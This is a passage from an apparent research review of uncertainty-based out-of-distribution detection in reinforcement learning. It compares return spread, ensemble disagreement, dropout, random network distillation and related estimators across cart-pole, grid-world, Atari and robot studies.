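The agent dropped many poles while it learned, so it may have learned wide return distributions for tilted, fast-moving poles. A high spread would then indicate that a pole is likely to fall, whatever its length. The thesis does not include a control experiment to test this. A researcher could keep the training pole, replace some of the agent's pushes with random ones until the pole fell, and record the spread during the fall. If the spread rose as much as it does with a long pole, it would be a sign of a likely fall rather than of a changed environment.

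The result at pole length 0.1 counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because the spread is three times the baseline even though the agent consistently completes all 500 steps. Stan suggests that a very short pole responds sharply to small pushes, which makes the predictions less certain. The pole might also wobble through combinations of angle and speed that often came before a fall in training. The thesis does not report which states the agent visited, so both explanations remain possible.

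The alarm at 0.1 is correct if the rule is meant to detect shift, because the environment has changed, but it is a false alarm for an operator who wants warning of failure. At 0.45 and 0.55, the rule misses real changes in the physics, but these do the agent no harm, so the misses count against it only as a shift detector. Overall, the rule detects six of the eight changed poles. Its alarms cover all four lengths at which Stan reports early failures, with one false alarm for failure, at 0.1. The alarm at 1.0 cannot be counted as a correct or false warning of failure without knowing how those episodes ended.

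### One agent and one threshold

Stan fixed the random seed at 420, so the results are repeatable but don't show how much they would vary between agents. The 100 episodes at each pole length all use the same trained network and differ only in their small random starting positions. An agent trained with a different seed could extrapolate differently and predict a narrower distribution for a long pole. Repeating the training with other seeds would take little compute on a task this small.

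The threshold of 0.01 was chosen by hand, but any threshold between 0.0002 and 0.41 would have given the same eight labels. The exact value would matter for lengths between 0.55 and 1.0, where the spread rises from 0.19 to 2.18 and the thesis has no measurements.

The thesis also gives no false-alarm rate. To estimate one, Stan would have had to run further sets of episodes at length 0.5 and count how often their averages exceeded the baseline by more than 0.01. The tiny differences at 0.45 and 0.55 suggest averages over 100 episodes are stable for this agent. A practical alarm would have to rely on far fewer steps, and the spread at a single step probably fluctuates much more than these averages.

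In its current form, the measure cannot give an early warning, because nobody can tell where the second half of an episode begins until the pole has fallen and the episode is over.

The second halves also cover different times. A full episode contributes steps 251 to 500, while an episode that ends after 40 steps contributes steps 21 to 40. The scores of many detectors drift during normal episodes. To remove this drift, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares each score after a fault with the score at the same step of an undisturbed episode with the same random seed. The paper reports that this correction reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely above chance, on a simulated lunar-landing task. That detector tracked the divergence of trajectories, not return spread,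 so its figures do not apply to the pole task. But drift could also explain part of the difference between long and short episodes in Stan's data. A fairer comparison would be between step 30 with a long pole and step 30 with the training pole.

### Robots that read the spread

*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2023) describes a small drone that becomes more cautious when its return distribution widens. The drone has four lasers that detect obstacles up to four metres away. An implicit quantile network (IQN) agent, trained in simulation among randomly placed obstacles, chooses its speed and direction. The agent ranks actions by conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst fraction α of predicted returns. This is the ordinary mean when α = 1 and the mean of the worst tenth when α = 0.1.

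To set α during flight, the method computes a lower-tail variance, the average squared distance between the median and the quantiles in the lower half of the distribution. A possible crash raises this variance, but an equally unlikely windfall does not. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, their update rule simplifies to

α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−w))

where w falls by one for each unit by which the lower-tail variance rises. If w is 4, α is 0.98 and the drone is almost indifferent to risk. If the variance then rises by 6, α drops to 0.21.

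The rule responds to changes in the variance during a flight and has no reference value from training. In a room that was unfamiliar from take-off, the variance might start high and stay high, so α would hardly move. A shift detector would need to compare the variance with its usual level in training, as Stan does with the training pole.

The drone handled ordinary risk well. In 100 simulated rooms with twelve obstacles each, it collided in 15% of flights, compared with 41% for an agent with α fixed at 1 and 17% for one with α fixed at 0.1. It reached the goal in 11.8 seconds on average, compared with 18.5 for the most cautious agent. In one flight that Liu and colleagues plot, the variance rose as the drone entered the cluttered middle of the room and fell after the drone had passed through.

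They also flew the drone in real rooms, among artificial trees, boards and cylinders that were not in the simulator. It completed all 15 flights, whereas the agent with α fixed at 1 crashed in five of 15. Moving from simulation to reality is a distribution shift, but the paper does not compare the variance in the two settings. The new objects may also have produced inputs similar to those in training, since the agent sensed them only as distances along four laser beams.

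Every agent got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle, which was the closest thing to a test on an unfamiliar situation. Liu and colleagues think such shapes were rare in training, but they do not report whether the lower-tail variance rose there. They define this variance as uncertainty that does not depend on what the agent knows. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of small drones, also presents the method as a way to manage risk in cluttered spaces.

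*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) switches a four-legged robot between an ordinary walking policy and a cautious one, based on the interquartile range of returns predicted by a quantile network. On a simulated track with random pushes, the range was higher when the robot stepped off a platform or crossed obstacles than when it was on safe ground. The switching controller also earned higher returns than the fixed policies in both good and bad episodes. But training had already included obstacles, rough slopes and random pushes, so the track mostly tested familiar risks rather than a changed environment.

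It is not clear why the interquartile range rose on that track. To teach caution, Shi and colleagues had added large penalties, each with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring at every step when the robot exceeded a safety limit, such as by tilting too steeply. Penalties this rare barely change an interquartile range, so the rise probably comes from other differences in return or from errors in the quantiles.

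The same paper does include a clear change in the environment. During training, the robot's body mass varied by between −0.5 and +1.0 kg, but in some simulated tests it carried a 4.5 kg arm. With the arm held still on flat ground, the cautious policy stayed up for 99% of the maximum episode length, compared with 19% for a standard policy. Shi and colleagues don't report whether the interquartile range changed. That measurement would have provided a second direct test of the hypothesis, on a much harder task than the cart and pole.

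Other work learns a return distribution without monitoring its width. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use one to train a walking robot whose caution an operator can adjust. When the real robot faced a 41 cm step, it refused to climb in 86% of trials on the cautious setting, and always tried and failed on the neutral and bold settings. This experiment tests ordinary risk, and the operator sets the robot's caution independently of the distribution's width. Schneider and colleagues leave open how well the learned distribution matches actual returns, and any warning based on its width would depend on that match. In simulated driving, Hoel and colleagues applied a threshold to return variance only within the training distribution, and used disagreement between value estimates in the test outside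 it.

### Missing from the larger comparisons

Recent benchmarks do not include a detector that uses the width of a return distribution. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine types of fault, and a later study by the same group compares fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. One reason for the omission may be that the benchmark gives each detector a record of states, actions, rewards and episode endings but not the agent's own predictions. The agent in the first comparison is also an ordinary DQN, which predicts only average returns.

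Charpentier and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds on the cart-pole task and two others, then disturbed the observations, the actions and physical parameters such as pole length. Three of their four methods estimate both epistemic variance and aleatoric variance, which is closely related to return spread, but they computed detection scores only from the epistemic estimates. The only direct evidence that return spread responds to a shift is therefore nine averages from one trained network.

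## How can an agent measure what it does not know about a value?

Most estimators of epistemic uncertainty compare several predictions of the same average return. If there are K predictions Qₖ(s, a) with mean Q̄(s, a), then

value disagreement = (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

The methods differ mainly in how they make the predictions agree on familiar data and diverge elsewhere. Researchers developed most of them for exploration, in which a learning agent tries actions with uncertain values to gain information. A detector uses the same uncertainty as a reason for caution.

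### Ensembles, heads and masks

In a full ensemble, each of the K members is a complete network with its own random initial weights, so the members may extrapolate differently. Zanger (2026) points out in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the compute and memory needed to train, store and run them grow in proportion to K.

A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of the variance. If the predictions of its K members are independent and Gaussian, the standard error of this estimate is about √(2/(K − 1)) of the true variance, which is 100% for three members, 47% for ten and 26% for thirty. The members don't change after training, so the error doesn't average out when the agent revisits a state.

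Bootstrapped DQN, an exploration method, can reduce computation by putting K small output heads on one shared network body. To make the heads differ, the training code draws a mask of K random bits for every stored transition, and head k trains on the transition only if its bit is 1. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.5 and there are ten heads, a transition reaches five heads on average, and about one transition in a thousand reaches none. For each training episode, the agent picks one head at random and uses it to choose actions until the episode ends.

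Besides the problem of shared features, this design is limited because masks can only vary which of the existing data each head trains on. If the return is about 99 from every familiar cart-and-pole state, it is also about 99 in every subset of the data. All the heads may then learn to predict 99 everywhere, including at angles the agent has never encountered, and separate networks can make the same mistake.

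### Fixed random networks

Randomized prior functions are meant to preserve disagreement where there are no data. Each member adds the output of a second network, p, whose random weights never change:

Qₖ(s, a) = f(s, a; θₖ) + β p(s, a; θ̂ₖ)

Training adjusts only θₖ, and the factor β sets the scale of the random part. Suppose the correct value of a familiar state is 99, and the random terms of two members are 30 and −20. Their trainable parts learn 69 and 119, so both sums are 99. At an unfamiliar state, the random terms might be 10 and 25, and the trainable parts might output 75 and 110. The two members then predict 85 and 135, so they disagree again.

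This works only if the trainable network stops cancelling the random one outside the training data. It also depends on β. Hoel and colleagues used ten members and β = 300 in a driving task with rewards of 10 and −10. They explain that a small β leaves too little spread to recognise unfamiliar situations, while a large β makes it hard for the trainable network to compensate. The right value also depends on the scale of the rewards. Neither β nor the number of members had much effect on driving performance within the training distribution, so good performance within that distribution does not show that the uncertainty estimate works.

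The method was originally an exploration technique, and Hoel and colleagues reused it for detection. Its theoretical basis is limited. Van der Vaart (2026) notes in *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* that random functions of this kind lack a theoretical motivation as Bayesian priors for neural networks.

### Sampling the weights

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. If it stays on afterwards, repeated runs on the same state give different Q-values, and their variance is the uncertainty estimate. The method applies to neural networks in general, and reinforcement learning researchers adopted it for exploration.

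With a fixed dropout rate, however, the variance need not fall as data accumulate. Suppose 256 units contribute equally to a predicted return of 99, and the network drops each with probability 0.1, rescaling the rest to keep the mean unchanged. The variance is then 99² × (0.1/0.9)/256, or about 4.3, however many times the agent has visited the state. At a state with a predicted return of 50, the same layer gives about 1.1. The uncertainty estimate can therefore shrink as the pole starts to fall over, because the predicted return is smaller. Dropout in earlier layers complicates this calculation, and some versions learn the dropout rate from the data.

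Van der Vaart's own algorithm, Sequential Monte Carlo DQN, is designed to sample networks from the posterior more directly. It starts with ten networks drawn from a prior distribution over weights. When new transitions arrive, it increases their influence in stages. At each stage, it reweights the networks by how well they fit the data, then updates them with noisy gradient steps (100 in the main experiments). It repeats this process whenever the target networks change. This makes training slow, but the trained agent takes no more compute to run than an ordinary ensemble of ten.

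Van der Vaart built this algorithm for exploration too, and tested it on tasks including Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves leads to the reward. The standard deviation of the Q-values stayed high in cells that the agent had not visited, as a detector would require. But this result comes from training, and Deep Sea gives every cell its own input, so it is weak evidence of how the uncertainty would respond to unfamiliar images or speeds.

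Bayesian methods typically fail when their assumptions about the prior or the noise are wrong. Most assume that the difference between a prediction and its Bellman target is Gaussian, but Van der Vaart's statistical tests rejected this on every benchmark task examined. In a deterministic task with a deterministic policy, the difference should not be random at all. The assumed noise level also affects the size of the estimated uncertainty. When the prior is weak, the posterior variance of a mean estimated from n observations with noise variance σ² is about σ²/n, so assuming a noise standard deviation ten times larger makes the posterior variance a hundred times larger.

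Tuning such an agent for reward can also weaken the uncertainty signal that an alarm needs. Raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with T below 1, narrows it and deliberately understates the uncertainty. If the assumptions were right, T = 1 should work best, but van der Vaart's agents scored higher on four small video games with T = 0.1 or T = 0. A prior learned from the weights of agents trained on other tasks nearly closed this gap in scores in three of the four games. More realistic noise distributions made learning much worse.

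### Shared targets

Networks that all train on the same wrong target end up agreeing on it, as A and B did earlier. Giving each network its own target can preserve their disagreement. Suppose a move earns 1 point and leads from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one, which three networks value at 20, 60 and 100. If each network uses its own prediction in the Bellman target, with γ = 0.99, their values for the move are 20.8, 60.4 and 100, so nearly all the disagreement remains. If all three train on the average prediction of 60, they all learn 60.4, and the disagreement at the familiar state disappears.

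Bootstrapped DQN therefore gives each member its own target network. Van der Vaart analysed this kind of update as an operation on a whole distribution of Q-values:

new Q = r + γQ′ + ε

Here Q′ is a random draw from the current distribution of values at the next state and action, and ε is the local uncertainty due to limited data. Van der Vaart proved that, in a simplified setting without neural networks, repeating this operation converges to the same distribution from any starting point. If the policy is fixed and ε averages zero, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary Bellman solution.

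In a long chain of states where each step adds independent uncertainty of variance 1, the final variance is 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50 for γ = 0.99. With a shared average target, the variance would stay at 1. If each member made the same error at every step instead of independent errors, the errors would add up to a variance of 1/(1 − γ)² = 10,000.

Giving each ensemble member its own target does not reveal an error that all members share. Q-learning values the next state by its highest estimated action value, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For two equally good actions whose estimates have independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the overestimate averages 0.56σ. Every member is subject to this bias, so they can agree on a value that is too high. Van der Vaart found such an overestimate in a small tabular task. It disappeared when the action was chosen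 using one sampled set of Q-values and valued using an independent set.

### Ensembles of return distributions

Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN), the algorithm of Hoel and colleagues, estimates both kinds of uncertainty at once. Each of its ten members is an implicit quantile network with a fixed random network added to it:

Zₖ,τ(s, a) = f_τ(s, a; θₖ) + β p_τ(s, a; θ̂ₖ)

One randomly chosen member drives in each training episode. Every transition then enters each member's memory with probability 0.5. A member trains on batches from its own memory, computes targets from its own predictions, and compares 32 sampled quantiles with 32 sampled targets using the quantile Huber loss. After training, the agent chooses the action with the highest mean over all members and quantiles. It also computes two variances:

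aleatoric = Var over τ of (mean over k of Zₖ,τ)

epistemic = Var over k of (mean over τ of Zₖ,τ)

The aleatoric variance is the spread of returns across the ensemble's averaged quantiles, and the epistemic variance is the disagreement among the ensemble's members about the value. The agent counts as confident only if each variance is below its own threshold.

Averaging the quantiles across ensemble members removes some of the error that could make return spread a warning of unfamiliar states. If the quantile errors at such a state are independent across ten members, averaging leaves only a tenth of the variance they add. EQN's return spread should therefore be a better measure of randomness but a weaker sign of unfamiliarity than a single network's.

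The two variances also do not add up to the total, because neither includes disagreement about the shape of the distribution. In the earlier example, two networks predict (9, 10, 10, 11) and (0, 4, 16, 20). Their means are equal, so the epistemic variance is zero and EQN would report no uncertainty from lack of knowledge, even though the predictions differ widely. The averaged quantiles are (4.5, 7, 13, 15.5), and EQN would report their variance, 19.6, as the randomness of the return. The total variance of all eight numbers is 34.25, so 14.6 is missing from both measures.

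Zanger's projection ensembles also measure differences in shape. Some members represent the return distribution by probabilities on fixed values, as C51 does, and others by quantiles, as QR-DQN does. The two kinds of network tend to generalise differently, which makes even a small ensemble diverse. The disagreement is the average 1-Wasserstein distance between pairs of members. For two sorted lists of quantiles of equal length, the distance is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries, which is 7.5 for the two members above.

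All members of a projection ensemble train on the same target, a mixture of their distributions, so their disagreement covers only one step. To carry it through the future, the algorithm trains an additional network to predict a bonus:

bonus(s, a) = disagreement(s, a) + γ × average bonus at the next state and action

Zanger designed this algorithm for exploration. On Deep Sea grids of up to 100 by 100, it roughly halved the median number of unsuccessful episodes compared with earlier methods. It needed four return-distribution networks, whereas two of the methods it was compared with used 20 Q-networks. Performance dropped when all ensemble members used the same representation or when the bonus covered only one step.

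The learned bonus has a drawback for detection. An agent computes the current disagreement afresh at every state, but a network predicts the part of the bonus that refers to the future. Training constrains that prediction only on familiar data, so it could be far too low at an unfamiliar state.

Some disagreement also remains however much data the agent has, because the members cannot represent every distribution exactly. Suppose the fixed values run from 0 to 100 in steps of 2, and a state's return is certain to be 99. The quantile member can put all its quantiles at 99, while the other member's closest match is an even split between 98 and 100. The distance between them is 1, even though the return is certain. If the return were certain to be 98, the distance would be zero. More fixed values would reduce this effect, but a detector would still have to allow for it.

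In another of Zanger's experiments, agents on a Deep Sea grid of size 50 ignored the reward and always chose the action whose predicted return distribution had the highest variance. The number of states they reached depended strongly on whether the network represented the distribution with fixed values or quantiles. The width of a predicted distribution in rarely visited states therefore depends partly on the chosen representation.

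### Novelty now and uncertainty later

Random network distillation replaces the ensemble with two networks. One, g, has fixed random weights. The other, f, learns to reproduce g's outputs on the states the agent visits. The uncertainty score is the prediction error:

score(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖²

The error in f's prediction of g should be small at familiar states and larger at new ones. It was designed as a reward for exploration. Zanger proved that for infinitely wide networks the expected error equals the variance of a deep ensemble, which gives the score a theoretical basis it previously lacked. Real networks are finite, however, and f may generalise well enough to reproduce g at a new state, which would make the error small there too.

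The score also does not depend on rewards or on what comes after the current state. Suppose an agent learns from recorded drives over a bridge, all of which stop halfway. The entrance is familiar, so the novelty score there is close to zero, but the value of driving on depends on the unseen half. If that half begins 20 steps ahead and its value has an uncertainty of variance 100, then with a discount factor of 0.99 it contributes a variance of 100 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67, to the value at the entrance. Conversely, a new colour on the railings might raise the novelty score although it has no effect on the return.

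Zanger's universal value-function uncertainties keep the two-network design but include the future. They treat the random network g as if it were a value function and work out the reward for which it would be correct:

synthetic reward = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

Another network, u, then learns values from this reward in the usual way, and the squared difference between u and g is the uncertainty. Where the data cover the whole future, u can match g. At the entrance to the bridge, u learns from its own prediction for the next state, so its error is γ times the error at that next state. An error of 10 at the unseen half becomes 8.2 at the entrance, whose square is again about 67.

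A single squared error is a noisy estimate of a variance, so using several output heads helps. Zanger proved that, again for infinitely wide networks, the method matches the variance of a full ensemble of value functions. The experiments used agents that learned several tasks from recorded data. "Universal" in the name refers to value functions that take a description of the task or policy as an extra input.

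Evidential critics have the cheapest design, with one network and one run per state. A critic is the part of an agent that estimates values. An evidential critic outputs a mean and three further numbers, ν, α and b, which describe a distribution over the true mean and the noise variance:

aleatoric = b/(α − 1)

epistemic = b/(ν(α − 1))

The number ν acts like a count of observations, so a larger ν means less epistemic uncertainty. Evidential PPO (2025) uses this idea to help the agent explore and keep learning in tasks whose dynamics change during training.

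The weakness is that the data cannot determine the split. With α = 2, the settings b = 1, ν = 1 and b = 0.4, ν = 0.25 imply the same distribution of observed returns, but the epistemic variance is 1 with the first pair and 1.6 with the second. The split therefore depends on an additional penalty or prior that the designer chooses. At unfamiliar states, ν is another network output that no data constrain, and it can be wrongly large.

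### Running costs and original purposes

The table assumes ten members or samples, except for the projection ensemble.

| Method | Work for each decision | First built for |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped heads | One shared body, ten small heads | Exploration |
| Full ensemble | Ten networks | Prediction and general uncertainty |
| Randomized priors | Twenty networks, half of them fixed | Exploration |
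| Monte Carlo dropout | One network, run ten times | General uncertainty |
| Sequential Monte Carlo DQN | Ten networks | Exploration |
| EQN | Twenty networks, queried at 32 quantile levels | Risk estimates and detection |
| Projection ensemble | Four networks and a bonus network | Exploration |
| Random network distillation | Two networks besides the agent's own | Exploration |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | Two networks besides the agent's own | Value uncertainty from recorded data |
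| Evidential critic | One network | Learning and exploration under changing dynamics |

For a network as small as a cart-and-pole agent's, even twenty runs take little time, and the members can run in parallel. The extra computation matters more for large image-processing networks and small onboard computers. Ensembles also take longer to train. On a desktop computer, with code not optimised for speed, Hoel and colleagues needed 12 hours for DQN, 24 for an implicit quantile network, 72 for the ensemble with randomized priors and 96 for EQN.

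Success in exploration is only indirect evidence that an uncertainty estimator will work as an alarm. If a learning agent overestimates the uncertainty of an action, it tries the action, collects data and corrects the estimate. A frozen agent can't make this correction, so the same state can set off a false alarm on every visit. Exploration depends mainly on how the uncertainty estimates of the available actions compare within a state, whereas an alarm with a fixed threshold needs estimates that are comparable across all states.

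## Does disagreement among value estimates separate familiar from unfamiliar situations?

Disagreement among value estimates has separated familiar from unfamiliar situations well in several small simulated tasks, but no way of estimating it has worked in every study. Ensembles did well in a grid world, but similar ensembles scored at or below chance elsewhere. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers trained the networks and which situations they labelled unfamiliar.

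### A mirrored grid and a moving landing pad

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 12 by 4 grid. The agent started in the left half and had to get past a wall to a goal in the right half. It lost one point per step and earned 100 for reaching the goal. For the test, they swapped the two halves, so the agent started on the right and the goal was on the left. They compared ten bootstrapped heads, with and without fixed random networks, against dropout with a fixed rate and dropout with a learned rate (concrete dropout).

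The evaluation used copies of each agent saved over 10,000 training episodes. With both bootstrap versions, average disagreement was higher in the mirrored grid throughout training, and the random networks widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirrored grid early on, but the order reversed later. These averages can differ even if many individual states overlap, so they don't show how many states a threshold would classify correctly.

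In their 2020 paper, Sedlmeier and colleagues changed the grid in steps, each time moving the range of start columns one square to the right and the range of goal columns one square to the left. They did the same with LunarLander, a simulated rocket landing, by moving the landing pad down and to the right. They flagged a sample as shifted when its uncertainty exceeded a threshold set from training data, and reported the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged samples that were shifted) and recall (the share of shifted samples that were flagged).

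In the grid world, the bootstrap methods scored between 0.674 for the smallest change and 0.958 for the fifth. On LunarLander, the best score was 0.903, for bootstrapped heads with random networks at the largest change. Concrete dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the grid world and between 0.280 and 0.484 on LunarLander. Its scores had no clear relation to the size of the change.

The lower bootstrap scores are partly due to the labels. After the smallest change to the grid, 16 of the 25 possible pairs of start and goal columns had also occurred in training, yet every sample was labeled OOD, and no detector can separate identical states. By the fifth change there is no overlap, so some of the improvement with stronger shifts comes from more accurate labels.

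F1 also depends on the proportion of samples that are shifted. A detector that flags every sample scores 0.667 if half are shifted, almost as high as the weakest bootstrap result, and 0.889 if four fifths are. The paper doesn't report this proportion, and an agent that wanders without finding its goal produces more samples per episode. The high F1 scores are therefore harder to interpret than an AUROC would be. They are also averages over 30 evaluation episodes, not 30 separately trained agents.

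### Long poles and degraded screens

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested dropout, ensembles and DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units. In the cart-pole task, they varied gravity, the pushing force, the masses and the pole length from one tenth to ten times their normal values. They also altered the physics of a pendulum task and degraded the images in the video game Pong. They then kept only the versions in which the trained agent failed.

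The paper's main results are the best of five trials, so they overstate every method's typical performance. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, but its mean was 0.883. DropConnect's mean was almost the same, at 0.880. This is the only cart-pole shift for which the paper reports both means. Dropout's mean was between 0.69 and 0.71 on three other shifts.

On the pendulum, dropout averaged 0.61 to 0.68 and the ensemble 0.57 to 0.60. Dropout's scores come from tests with stronger gravity, a longer pole and a heavier one, while the ensemble's come from tests with a shorter pole and a lighter one. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro call dropout the best method on this task, but the difference in scores could reflect the shifts as well as the estimators. The pendulum agents also used a different learning algorithm, designed for continuous actions, so the lower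 scores may not be due to the task alone.

The Pong results compare methods on the same shifts. The table gives mean AUROCs for the third, fourth and fifth of five severity levels.

| Corruption | Estimator | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Ensemble | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.825 |
| Gaussian noise | DropConnect | 0.681 | 0.744 | 0.815 |
| Random black and white pixels | Ensemble | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.830 |
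| Random black and white pixels | DropConnect | 0.691 | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Motion blur | Ensemble | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.834 |
| Motion blur | DropConnect | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| Pixelation | Ensemble | 0.823 | 0.634 | – |
| Pixelation | DropConnect | 0.589 | 0.558 | – |

Stronger noise made detection easier, but stronger blur and pixelation made it harder. This may be because noise adds patterns the networks have never seen, while blur and pixelation remove detail. If the ball and paddles fade into the background, the networks may all predict the same middling value. Stronger blur or pixelation would then make the shift smaller in the features the networks use, even though it is larger by the designer's measure.

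The ensemble scored exactly 0.823 on the milder pixelation in all five trials, which suggests that the trials reused the same trained networks. If so, the small variation in the Pong scores is not evidence that newly trained networks would perform equally well.

### Observations of pure noise

In a test that looks easy, Charpentier and colleagues replaced every observation with standard Gaussian noise that did not depend on the agent's actions. They used the cart-pole task, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm. For each of 20 copies of the agent saved during training, they compared ten noisy episodes with ten normal ones.

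Dropout and ensembles detected the noise poorly, even with 80 dropout samples and 80 networks in the main experiments. In the cart-pole task, about 79% of the random pole angles are beyond the 15-degree limit at which an episode ended. Checking only whether the angle exceeds that limit would give an AUROC of about 0.90.

Two other methods, deep kernel learning and the posterior network, scored very high. Both use a single neural network and estimate how far its features are from familiar ones. Deep kernel learning feeds the features into a Gaussian process, whose variance returns to its prior level far from a set of learned reference points. The posterior network estimates the density of training data around the features and treats low density as a lack of evidence. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the network, the uncertainty of both methods becomes high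 as almost any input is scaled up without limit. This gives them an advantage on observations far outside the normal range, but it doesn't guarantee high uncertainty when a longer pole produces ordinary angles and speeds.

Results for the milder disturbances were more mixed. When the researchers multiplied the observations by a random factor, both methods' uncertainty rose with the strength of the disturbance. Changes to the effect of the agent's actions were hardest to detect, and none of the four methods is guaranteed to detect them.

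### Simulated robots and later game levels

Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tested a different kind of agent on harder tasks in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy and a value network, using only data from recent versions of the policy. The tasks were four simulated robots and four Atari games. For the robots, the unfamiliar conditions were 50 random combinations of changes to gravity, friction or body dimensions. For the games, the unfamiliar states came from recordings of people playing levels that the agents had not reached.

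Besides dropout, DropConnect and ensembles, they tested Masksembles, a method from image classification that applies four fixed masks to one network. Each mask switches off a different set of units, so the four submodels share some weights. The table gives the AUROC of value disagreement, followed by the agent's reward as a percentage of an ordinary PPO agent's.

| Task | Masksembles | Dropout | Ensemble of four |
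|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.76 (87%) | 0.40 (66%) | 0.74 (23%) |
| Ant | 0.82 (94%) | 0.31 (48%) | 0.17 (19%) |
| Walker2d | 0.76 (79%) | 0.40 (22%) | 0.97 (4%) |
| Swimmer | 0.88 (85%) | 0.87 (44%) | 0.93 (15%) |
| Seaquest | 0.82 (90%) | 0.81 (88%) | 0.51 (3%) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.73 (77%) | 0.93 (90%) | 0.59 (9%) |
| Berzerk | 0.78 (111%) | 0.57 (96%) | 0.51 (44%) |
| Space Invaders | 0.58 (68%) | 0.58 (82%) | 0.49 (31%) |

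Masksembles was the only method that stayed above chance on every task while keeping most of the reward. Disagreement among its value estimates and disagreement among its policies both averaged 0.77. The ensemble's 0.97 on Walker2d is misleading because its policy had collapsed and produced very little variation in the familiar data, so almost anything else was easy to distinguish from it.

The ensembles earned low rewards, so they are a poor test of value disagreement in a competent agent. Each of the four networks trained on experience pooled from all four, so about three quarters of its data came from other policies. PPO is not designed to handle such data, and Bykovets and colleagues suspect that this prevented the networks from learning.

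Training the four networks separately did not solve the problem. Value disagreement then tended to be lower in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.34 on Walker2d, 0.26 on Swimmer, 0.16 on Ms. Pac-Man and 0.33 on Space Invaders. One likely reason is that each network estimated the return of its own policy. If one policy earns 100 points from a state and another earns 200, their value networks will disagree by 100 points even if both are perfectly accurate.

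On Swimmer, individual members averaged about 171 points, but their combined policy scored 0.4. If the data treated as familiar came from this combined policy, it may have consisted of states that no member had encountered much in training.

Reward and detection also conflicted in a search over 190 settings per method and task, this time with noisy observations as the shift. Ensembles could reach good detection scores but rarely learned good policies, and adding submodels improved detection without improving reward. By contrast, Charpentier and colleagues found little difference between 10 and 80 networks. Both results are plausible, because adding networks reduces sampling noise most when there are few, and never removes errors that all the networks share.

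### Ensembles trained to disagree

More recent work uses value disagreement in new ways, though it does not always test detection directly. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, train an ensemble to disagree outside familiar conditions. Each network learns ordinary Bellman targets from the normal simulator. On data from a simulator with randomized physics, it instead incurs a penalty for predictions close to its target:

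penalty = exp(−(Q − target)²/(2δ²))

δ sets how far away a prediction must be before the penalty becomes small. After training, the method measures the ensemble's variance on a limited dataset from the intended environment. If the variance is high, it widens the range of randomized physics and trains further before deployment. The paper reports reliable OOD detection on simulated robots and a four-legged robot.

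This design gives the networks examples of unfamiliar conditions, which the earlier studies did not. But the penalty pushes each network away from its own target, not away from the other networks. If two networks both have a target of 50, predictions of 60 and 60 incur the same penalty as predictions of 60 and 40, although the variance is zero for the first pair and 100 for the second. The ensemble therefore still relies on different initial weights to make the networks' predictions diverge. Also, if an ensemble trained on randomized pole lengths detected longer poles well, that would be little evidence that it could detect a faulty sensor.

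*Uncertainty Uses in Reinforcement Learning Both Training and Deployment* (Krupani, Bryant and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble of networks, each predicting a Gaussian return distribution, for a simulated aircraft that must fly past a detector. By 200,000 training steps, value disagreement had fallen to about 37% of its 100,000-step level in an ordinary agent and to 19% in an agent that earned a bonus for visiting uncertain states. The levels became similar after 300,000 to 400,000 steps.

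These measurements come from the training environment, so they don't test detection of distribution shift. In the deployment demonstration, the aircraft switches to a backup controller when the average return variance is high. It is therefore responding to return spread in a familiar risky area rather than to value disagreement after a shift.

Some papers treat the link between disagreement and unfamiliarity as established. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, describes ensemble variance as a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in unseen regions, citing general research on deep ensembles. The ensemble in the 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues predicts next states, so its scores are not evidence about value disagreement.

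### Estimator, training stage and shift strength

Dropout has the weakest record overall, although it scored 0.93 on Ms. Pac-Man. Its uncertainty doesn't necessarily fall as data accumulate, which fits the reversals in the mirrored grid. Ensembles and bootstrapped heads work well in some DQN agents, particularly on the grid world, the cart-pole task and Pong, but they failed on pure noise. Masksembles, deep kernel learning and the posterior network look promising, but each was the favoured method in only one of these comparisons.

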